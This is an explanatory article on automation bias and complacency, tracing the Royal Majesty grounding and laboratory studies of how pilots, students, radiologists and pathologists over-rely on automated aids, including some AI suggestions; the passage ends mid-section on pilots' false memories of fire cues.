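# Automation bias and resilient trust between people and automated systems

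## What automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, a doctor might accept the software's diagnosis without studying the scan, or a navigator might read the ship's position off a screen and stop looking out of the window. Most research on automation bias comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The early work concerned aircraft cockpits, and later studies covered ships, control rooms, hospitals and, recently, language models. A 1995 shipping accident illustrates most of what the term covers.

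### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Her officers believed she was about 17 miles away, in the Boston traffic lanes. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the position error to a cable in its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

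Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver had separated at its connector. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating new positions from the last known one using the ship's speed and compass heading. The calculation did not account for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west-southwest, and the autopilot, which steered by the receiver's positions, no longer corrected for the drift.

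The receiver did give warnings. It chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR, in small characters, on a screen of about 3 by 3.5 inches in the chart room behind the bridge console. The installer had not connected the receiver's external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The officers had come to depend on a separate autopilot alarm, which sounded when the receiver's position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position were more than 200 metres apart. Once the receiver too was dead reckoning, both devices used the same compass and speed log, so their positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent until the ship reached the shoal.

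The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot could only repeat what the receiver showed. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them. The second officer said he treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The depth sounder's alarm was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. At 3 metres, it might have alerted the bridge as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

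That evening there was also evidence that didn't depend on instruments. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target roughly when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes. Glare on the water kept him from seeing it, but he assumed it was the right buoy because the GPS and the radar map showed the ship on track. It was probably another buoy, many miles to the west. On the next watch the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. He told the master he had seen the second buoy of the lanes when he had not, and explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

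The NTSB reported that the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, though the times in the ship's log give a little over 33. Its investigators wrote that the officers were, in effect, "sailing the map display". The probable cause included the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had.

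### Two kinds of error

To explain why the officers believed the map, the NTSB cited the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who had defined automation bias in 1996. In their definition, people use automated cues as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, that replaces vigilant seeking and processing of information. Officers who consult a GPS receiver, or give it more weight than a glimpse of a light on the horizon, show this bias only if they stop checking other information once they have the GPS reading.

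Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, a writer sends off a letter with "form" where she meant "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing, and she would have had to go looking for the mistake to find it. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows the satnav into a street past a sign that marks it as closed. He either gave the sign too little weight or never took it in.

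Errors of omission and commission both occurred on the Royal Majesty. The omission was that nobody looked for a fault in the GPS for a day and a half, because no alarm sounded. The second officer's conduct was closer to commission, because he trusted the false position on the display and held his course despite what his lookouts were telling him.

### Complacency

Complacency, the older term, came from aviation incident reports, whose analysts applied it to crews who had stopped watching equipment they assumed to be in order. Complacency here means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires. Automation bias concerns how people use the system's output when they make a judgement. The officers who copied coordinates every hour from the same screen that showed SOL and DR, without registering the letters, were monitoring the receiver badly. The chief officer made a biased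 decision when he relied on the map to identify the buoy he had found.

Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to each. For example, someone who makes an omission error by missing an unflagged fault may have looked too seldom, or may have looked and taken the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong. An observer would see the same error in either case.

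The same review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The Royal Majesty case does not fit this finding well. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the NTSB described officers whom automation had reduced to passive watching. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator may lose interest in overseeing a system that works faultlessly. Either complacency also occurs without the competing tasks used in the laboratory, or idle officers fail to monitor well for a different reason. The next section discusses monitoring experiments that bear on this question.

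### How much the machine does

The mistakes a person can make depend on the job the machine has taken over. A decision aid alerts a person, or recommends a diagnosis or an action, and leaves the decision to the person. Researchers use the term "level of automation" for how much of a task the machine performs, from showing information to choosing an action and carrying it out.

The Royal Majesty's bridge had equipment at several points in that range. The GPS receiver supplied a position, and the radar map displayed it next to the planned track. The position-fix alarm was a straightforward decision aid. The autopilot, in the mode the crew had chosen, selected steering corrections and carried them out. Bad advice from a decision aid does harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an autopilot with bad data keeps steering without anyone's approval until someone intervenes. Commission errors are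 therefore mainly a risk with decision aids. As the level of automation rises, safety depends more on whether someone is still monitoring the system.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as using or following the system. This distinction is a reason to be careful about saying that the officers trusted the GPS too much.

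Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the state of having made oneself vulnerable. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with the other things that affect behaviour. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, confidence in one's own skill, and the time and effort needed to switch the system on. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still run the plant by hand because engaging the controller takes too much effort. Another may doubt the controller but use it because they are busy with other tasks. So researchers can't tell what people will do from a questionnaire about trust, or how far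 people trusted the machine from a record of what they did.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms in *Humans and Automation* in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, which can result in poor monitoring or biased decisions, and it includes both complacency and automation bias. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators refused to use automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, and observed that it can promote both misuse and disuse. Much of what the NTSB criticized in the work of the bridge's designers and the cruise line would count as abuse: a critical warning in another room, an alarm left unconnected,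 and three weeks of on-the-job training with no test.

### Why "trust it more" and "trust it less" both fail

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This rules out the two most common pieces of advice, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that an aid gives the right answer in 90 cases out of 100, that a person working alone gets 80 right, and that their mistakes are unrelated, so that both are wrong in only 2 cases. A person who always follows the aid scores 90. One who ignores it scores 80. Now let someone follow it in a share *p* of the cases, without any sense of which cases are the bad ones. The expected score is

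90*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 + 10*p*,

which can never leave the range from 80 to 90. Telling this person to trust the aid more or less only moves *p*. Someone who followed the aid in exactly the cases where it was right, and fell back on personal judgement in the others, would score 98.

General warnings against automation bias can do harm. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person who would be right in 80% of cases alone always follows it. If warnings persuade the person to follow the aid only half the time, they ignore 5 of its 10 wrong answers and get 4 of those cases right. But they also ignore 45 of its correct answers and get 9 of those cases wrong. Commission errors fall by half, but the person's score drops from 90 to 85. If the person were more accurate than the aid, relying on it less would raise the score, but not as much as learning to tell when the aid is right.

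The Royal Majesty's officers were in much the same position. Their GPS had served well for three and a half years, and when it worked it was accurate to within 100 metres. An officer who always distrusted it would have navigated worse on almost every voyage. The officers had no noticeable sign that this voyage was different. They had seen SOL and DR flash up many times during brief losses of signal, and the NTSB thought that they had perhaps learned to pay the letters little attention. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what the system can do, which a later section covers in full. Even a well-calibrated officer, who knew exactly how rarely the GPS failed, would have needed a way to find out that it had failed that afternoon.

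### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Some researchers dispute that a term like complacency explains anything. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made complacency their main example of such a term in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). They argue that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large notion into measurable parts, that it cannot be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

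The most serious charge is that complacency cannot be falsified as an explanation. In the Royal Majesty case, the officers are said to have missed the letters on the screen because they were complacent, but the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed the letters. No observation could count against that explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that the field pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

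In a 2008 reply to critics, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload, and trust in automation. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, that the three are distinct from performance, and that claims about them can be proved false. This is a good defence of those three concepts. If researchers can measure workload separately, for example, they can test whether high workload slows a pilot's reactions. But the three concepts don't include complacency, the critics' chosen example. Trust is the closest of them, but it is an attitude, whereas complacency is a shortfall in monitoring.

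The dispute continued after that exchange. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, argued that the discipline is losing credibility and cited the 2004 critique as part of their evidence. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) answered that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the critique. That verdict is too strong, at least for complacency, because the paper was discussing the critique as an attack on situation awareness. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, still maintained that the field remains entrenched in the achievements of the last century.

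Defining complacency as monitoring less than the situation requires partly answers the objection, because it describes behavior without assuming a state of mind. But the explanation is still circular unless someone measures the monitoring separately from the failure it is supposed to explain. That requires a record of how often a person looked and a standard for how often they should have looked. The NTSB had neither. Its investigators could list what the officers missed, but not where they had looked during the voyage. An experimenter who controls both the task and the failures can record how often people look and set the standard in advance.

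## Why people stop checking reliable automation

The best-supported explanation of complacency starts from the limits of attention. A person doing several tasks at once can attend closely to only one or two of them, and a task that a machine has done well so far is the obvious one to stop checking.

An operator steers a simulated aircraft by hand, pumps fuel between its tanks, and watches engine gauges that an automatic routine also monitors. If she neglects the steering, the aircraft drifts off course within seconds, and if she neglects the fuel, a tank runs low within minutes. Nothing happens when she neglects the gauges, because the routine catches the faults. So she checks them a little less often and spends the time on steering and fuel, where she can see the benefit. Nothing goes wrong, so checking even less seems safe, and she gradually stops monitoring without ever deciding to. When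 the routine then misses a fault, the gauge shows it plainly, but she is looking elsewhere and no alarm alerts her.

If this is right, people should miss failures mainly when other work competes for their attention, and they should miss more once they have come to rely on the machine.

### Experiments with competing tasks

An early laboratory study of complacency found almost none. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some of them with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. The people who had been using it found the conflicts about as well as those who had worked without it, but watching the display was their only task.

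Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added competing tasks. Their 40 participants flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected and dealt with engine malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine caught about 88% of malfunctions at its better setting and only a little over half at its worse setting. The setting stayed the same for some participants and switched every ten minutes for others.

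Participants whose automated routine stayed at one setting detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine kept switching settings detected 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. In another experiment, participants monitored only the gauges, without the steering and fuel tasks, and detected about 97% whether or not the setting changed. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and people missed the faults because they had other tasks to do.

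The 33% and 82% figures come from comparing steady automation with changing automation, not good automation with bad. Some people in the steady condition worked with an automated routine that missed nearly half the malfunctions. Its consistency seems to have let their attention go elsewhere, perhaps because a routine that keeps changing gives people a reason to keep checking.

The routine in this experiment failed repeatedly, while real equipment may fail only once in years, so the results may not apply to it. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used one failure in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple watching task with no flight simulation. People doing all three flight tasks were worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting engine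 malfunctions when the engines were under manual control. More of them caught the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The group that only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

The third group may help explain why the Royal Majesty's officers failed to monitor even though they had little competing work. Molloy and Parasuraman found that performance on the simple watching task also fell between the first ten minutes and the last, although people had nothing else to do. People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. So people can stop noticing for at least two reasons. They may be attending to other tasks, or the display may be too dull to hold their attention. The second reason fits the ship's officers better. It also means that relieving an operator of other duties may not help, because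 the remaining job may be too monotonous to do well.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded where people looked, which none of these experiments did. They used an eye tracker with experienced air traffic controllers, who had an aid that pointed out future conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to point out a conflict, the controllers were worse at finding it than when they worked without the aid. The eye tracking linked the conflicts the controllers missed to fewer looks at the radar display. The study also shows the effect in professionals. The NTSB had no eye-tracking record for the ship's officers.

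If people stop paying attention to an automated task because they have nothing to do, having them do it manually for a while should restore some of that attention. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried two ways of deciding when to hand a task back, one based on a model and the other on the operator's own performance. Both improved monitoring of the automation.

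Differences between people fit the theory less well. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, reviewed a similar experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while steering and managing fuel by hand. Students who scored high for complacency did worse at both monitoring and steering. If they had only moved their attention from the gauges to the steering, their steering should have been better. Their complacency scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday mental slips, which means that the two scores share about half their variance, and at 0.60 with a measure of proneness to boredom. The complacency questionnaire may therefore have picked out people whose attention wanders in general, as well as people who rely too readily on machines.

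### When looking less is the sensible choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove bad monitoring. Nobody can watch every display all the time. The best schedule is to check each one only as often as its importance and its chance of going wrong justify, and even someone who keeps to that schedule will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that a person checked less often than the schedule requires. Moray and Inagaki called someone who checks exactly as often as required "eutactic".

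The simplest version of such a standard is a rule about costs. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's output is wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and *c* the cost of a check. If a check always reveals the error in time, it is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an unnoticed error costs $500 and checking an output costs $2. If 1% of outputs contain an error, the expected loss from not checking is 0.01 × $500 = $5 per output, so checking is worthwhile. If the error rate is 0.1%, the expected loss is $0.50, which is less than the cost of a check. The break-even error rate is 2/500, or 0.4%. Someone who stops checking a machine with a lower error rate will eventually miss an error, but stopping is still the right decision because checking every output would cost more than the expected errors.

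The same rule can explain why competing tasks matter so much. Checking takes time that the person could have used for something else. A person with only gauges to watch gives up almost nothing by looking at them. If adding a steering task raises the value of what they give up from 2 to 10, the break-even error rate rises from 0.4% to 2%, so a machine with a 1% error rate is no longer worth checking. An observer would see the same behaviour whether the person's attention had drifted or they had divided it sensibly. Telling the two apart in the 1993 experiment would require values for the harm done by a missed engine fault and by a steering error.

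People also don't know *p* and have to estimate it from experience. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea of the error rate. After *n* correct outputs and no wrong ones, it gives the chance that the next is wrong as 1/(*n* + 2). After 18 correct outputs, that chance is 1/20, or 5%, far above the break-even point of 0.4%. With a loss of 500 and a checking cost of 2, a person would need about 250 correct outputs in a row before it made sense to stop checking. Only outputs known to be correct count towards this total, but once people stop checking, they may keep counting outputs as correct without new evidence that they are.

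The rule does not excuse the officers of the Royal Majesty. The grounding cost about $7 million. If comparing the GPS with the Loran-C had taken a dollar's worth of an officer's time, a chance of error greater than one in seven million would have justified it. Their case is easy to judge because the check would have taken so little time and the loss was so large. But Moray and Inagaki's complaint is fair for most of the laboratory work, where the experimenters measured missed failures and did not say how much checking would have been enough.

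### Measuring the check

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin set out to measure this using AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. It runs by itself until a valve leaks or sticks or a sensor fails. Then an alarm comes on and a decision aid offers a diagnosis. The operator has to choose a repair, which takes 60 seconds, and the fault remains if the repair is wrong. Meanwhile, the operator records carbon dioxide levels once a minute and clicks on an icon that appears at random.

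AutoCAMS hides readings such as tank levels and flow rates until the operator clicks on them, then shows each one for ten seconds. This lets the computer log everything the operator opened before accepting a diagnosis. Because each fault has known symptoms, the researchers could also list the readings needed to check each diagnosis properly. They scored a person's checking as the share of those readings that he or she had opened.

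In the group's first experiment of this kind, the researchers told all participants that the aid might fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of all participants accepted a later wrong diagnosis, generally without having checked it properly. Most of these errors therefore looked like complacency, which the researchers measured this time by the information participants had failed to open.

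People who had met wrong diagnoses in training did not watch more closely while the aid was silent, when a fault might have occurred without an alarm. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested training with missed faults instead. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail, and for half of them the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. They excluded one student from the analysis for not following the procedure. In the test that followed, students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute during quiet periods, compared with about 14 for those who had only been warned. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students with that experience overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. At the second miss, the rates were 18% and 22%, since by then every student had experienced one.

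The same training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues concluded that people judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, even though one device provides both. The groups had only about a dozen members each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 80% and 18% is hard to attribute to chance.

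The log also linked individual students' checking to their errors. While the aid was still working correctly, students who would later accept its wrong diagnosis opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who would later reject it. Because this difference existed before the failure, it answers Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch then distinguished readings that are useful for a check from the smaller number that are strictly necessary. They had 56 engineering students use AutoCAMS for five 40-minute blocks. One group of 14 worked by hand throughout, and the other three groups had aids in the middle three blocks. One aid gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated also carried out the actions once the student agreed. All three aids raised the share of correct diagnoses to nearly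 100%, compared with about 91% by hand.

Over successive blocks, students with an aid opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, while still opening an average of about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Moray and Inagaki described this kind of efficient checking. It suggests that some of the apparent neglect in the 2008 experiment may have been harmless, because that experiment scored all the relevant readings. Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took the most work. They completed 97.6% of the check for faults they could settle with two readings, but 91.1% for the hardest faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. Students with the most automated aid skipped the most.

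AutoCAMS resolves only half of the objection, however. The researchers could say what a complete check of a diagnosis required, but not whether it was worth the time. In the 2012 experiment, students with an aid took between about 21 and 29 seconds from the alarm to the repair order, much of it presumably spent on checking. The aid was wrong once, after 18 correct diagnoses. Suppose a wrong repair added three minutes of work. Accepting every diagnosis would then lose an average of 180/19 seconds, or less than ten seconds, per fault. If time were all that mattered, skipping many of the checks would have been reasonable. Skipping them was still an error because the simulation represents a crew's air supply and the researchers had told the students to check every diagnosis. But students in a laboratory may not weigh an imaginary crew's air as a real operator would.

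### Looking but not seeing

At the end of the fourth block, the aid gave its one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid accepted it. The fault was not hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked by hand diagnosed it correctly. The kind of aid made no significant difference. Manzey and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

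This is harder to justify as a sensible way to save effort. Skipping a check saves the work of doing it, but these students had already done most of that work by finding and opening the right readings, and they gained nothing from it.

The timing suggests that the students who missed the error didn't notice the contradiction, rather than seeing it and siding with the aid. During the reliable blocks, they spent about as long on each reading as the students who later caught the error. When the wrong diagnosis came, those who caught it slowed down sharply, while the others kept their usual pace, as if the readings had confirmed the diagnosis again. Students who had seen the contradiction and were weighing it would probably have slowed down too. The slowing may have resulted from noticing the problem, so it doesn't show why some students noticed and others did not.

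The group therefore ran another experiment, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported in 2010 in *Misuse of automation*. The 88 participants were again engineering students, and they used only the most automated aid. The aid's final diagnosis was wrong. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and what those readings had shown.

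Eleven students accepted an automated aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one of the eleven knew that the data contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for accepting its diagnosis. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

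Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is on something else. Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) had already found evidence for it in the monitoring experiments. They tested whether people missed automation failures simply because the gauges were off to one side, by laying the monitoring display over the steering display so that a person who was steering already had the gauges in front of their eyes. People still monitored the automation poorly, so the remaining problem was attention rather than where they were looking.

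The evidence from recall is weaker than the name suggests, because it comes from four people and a memory test cannot fully separate not seeing from forgetting. Surprising contradictions are easy to remember, so the students who rejected the diagnosis had an advantage in the test. The three who reported a normal nitrogen flow may have read the number without comparing it with anything, then later recalled what the aid had led them to expect. Whether they forgot the number or never saw it, it had no effect on their decision.

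The finding also changes the simple rule for when to check, which assumes that a check always reveals an error. If a check reveals an error only with probability *d*, it is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. With an error rate *p* of 1%, a loss *L* of 500 and a cost *c* of 2, an attentive check with *d* = 1 prevents an average loss of 5, but an absent-minded one with *d* = 0.3 prevents only 1.5, which is less than it costs. An employer who counts completed checks would record both as the same.

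### The integrated model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey built their model around the way people withdraw attention from a machine they expect to be right. People do this both when they accept a machine's diagnosis without looking at the data and when they stop watching a gauge.

The model starts with complacency potential, a person's readiness to leave a machine unwatched. This depends on the person, such as their attitude to technology, and on the machine, such as how reliable and consistent it is. Whether the readiness has any effect depends on the situation, above all on how much other work the person has. Under a heavy workload, it biases the person's attention, so they check less of the raw information or look at it without taking it in. This does no harm while the machine is right, but leads to an omission or commission error when the machine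 is wrong.

Two feedback loops make the model change over time. In the first, each stretch without trouble makes the person more willing to leave the machine alone, and checking less makes them less likely to discover a reason to check. Other researchers have called this learned carelessness. In the second, noticing a failure makes the person less willing to leave the machine alone. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The first loop may explain why, since practice with a machine that works is mostly more experience of nothing going wrong.

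The experiment with 88 students tested both loops. Half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In each half, some students then saw five correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, and others saw 20. Of the 44 students who had seen an early error, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early error opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. This gap lasted the whole session, even as trust in the aid slowly recovered among those who had seen the early error.

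The loop that is supposed to build complacency did not appear in participants' behaviour. Among students who had not met a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 3 of 22 after 20, the opposite of the prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their checking also did not decline over the four blocks. Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects develop over months and years in real work, while their experiments lasted a few hours. That is a reasonable defence, but these experiments still give less support to the best-known part of the model, the slow slide into carelessness, than to the abrupt effect of a failure.

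The model also explains less about the student who saw that the data contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, because attention cannot account for his decision. He was one of eleven in Berlin, but experiments with pilots and clinicians have found many more people who had the contrary evidence in front of them and still took the machine's advice.

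## Why people follow wrong advice

Parasuraman and Manzey's review lists three main reasons researchers have proposed for why people follow a machine that is wrong. First, accepting an answer takes less mental effort than working one out. Second, people may believe the machine is better at the task than they are. Third, people who share a task with a machine may feel less responsible for the result, much as people tend to pull a rope less hard in a group than alone.

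These explanations predict different behaviour. If people follow machines to save effort, they should do so more when checking or disagreeing takes more work, and they should resist wrong advice once they have worked out the answer themselves. If they follow machines because they think the machines are more capable than they are, they should give the same advice less weight when it comes from a source they rate lower, and people who are confident in their own skill should be harder to mislead. If they follow machines because they feel less responsible, they should follow wrong advice less often when they are held accountable and more often when a second person shares the task. Few experiments were designed to compare these explanations, but many provide evidence about at least one of these predictions.

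### Saving mental effort

Crews sometimes skip items on a paper checklist, and an electronic one can keep track of what they have skipped. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) tested for other effects of the change by giving crews in a flight simulator an engine emergency in which the electronic checklist recommended the wrong action. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% followed the recommendation, while 25% of the crews with a paper checklist made the same mistake. Recordings showed that the crews with the electronic version also discussed less information before shutting the engine down.

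In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked pilots to find a new route around bad weather. Some sketched routes themselves, some asked the computer for a route that met conditions they had set, and some received a recommended route as soon as the problem came up. When the computer's plan was poor, pilots who received it unasked were more likely to accept it than those who had started on their own plans.

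In both studies, people thought less once they had an answer. That fits the idea that people follow advice to save effort, but doesn't prove it, because a crew that firmly believed the checklist would also have had little to discuss.

The same ambiguity affects an experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with a computerised aid and half with only the instruments. The aid alerted students when an event needed a response. When it gave no alert for such an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

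Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, concluded from this comparison that omission errors come from having the aid, not from a general tendency toward complacency. The unaided group did so well that the comparison rules out the students simply being inattentive people. But it can't rule out complacency as defined earlier, because the unaided students had no automated system to monitor. The report also found that the aid modestly improved performance on all the events it handled correctly, so the students had some reason to rely on it.

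In radiology, software can mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared two groups of similarly qualified professionals who read the same mammograms, one with the software's marks and one without. Of the cancers that the software had missed, readers without the marks detected 46% and readers with them detected 21%. The groups took part in separate studies, so differences between the readers may explain some of this large gap.

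A reader who looks only where the software has placed marks is saving effort. Another reader might study the whole image, notice a faint shadow, and dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. Both would miss the cancer, and detection rates can't be used to distinguish between the two causes.

A cleaner test would make disagreement more work and change nothing else. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, with 2,784 paid online workers in the United States. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, cites it. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. A sentence above each table gave a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these sentences themselves, without an AI, so that they could control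 which figures were wrong.

Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as incorrect and missed more errors, as the effort explanation predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group. Once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors, the accuracy of the two groups did not differ.

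So the extra work made people more willing to accept any suggestion, right or wrong. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, a far higher error rate than most real systems have. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, accuracy would depend mainly on leaving correct figures alone, and the typing requirement might look like an improvement. But reviewers would still miss more of the errors the company had hired them to catch.

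Laziness is a poor explanation for most of the errors in the experiment. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. People spent as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, about 55 seconds. They corrected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules about which emissions count. Many participants probably didn't understand the rules well enough to see these mistakes, so more effort of the same kind would not have helped them.

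Outside the laboratory too, it is hard to tell whether people follow advice because they can't check it or because they avoid the effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, which could happen for either reason or both.

Effort also can't explain why people work out the right answer and then give it up. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often pathology experts do this. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample and then saw an AI's estimate. The study classed each estimate as above or below a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of the total. That total includes assessments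 in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate must be higher among those where it was wrong and disagreed.

Time pressure should make saving effort more attractive. In the pathology experiment, the frequency of these reversals stayed at about 7% under time pressure, although the experts' estimates ended up further from the truth. There were too few reversals to do more than describe them, but in all 38 cases the expert had already done the thinking and followed the machine anyway.

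### Believing that the machine knows better

A real engine fire produces several signs, so a false fire warning is a good test of what pilots believe. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly a simulator with a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. When a message on the screen reported an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, even though its other indications stayed normal.

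This could have been caution. Shutting down a healthy engine costs far less than ignoring a fire. If ignoring a real fire is 100 times as costly as a needless shutdown, and *p* is the probability that the fire is real, the pilot should shut the engine down when

100*p* > 1 − *p*,

which is true for any *p* above about 1%. A pilot who thought the message was probably false could still have made the right choice.

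The pilots' memories count against this explanation. Afterwards, 67% recalled at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none. A pilot who was hedging against a doubtful alarm should have remembered that the alarm was the only evidence. These pilots seem to have believed there was a fire and filled in the signs that would normally come with it, much like the Berlin students who looked without seeing. But they may instead have formed the false memory later, to justify what they had done. We can't tell from an interview after the flight when it formed.

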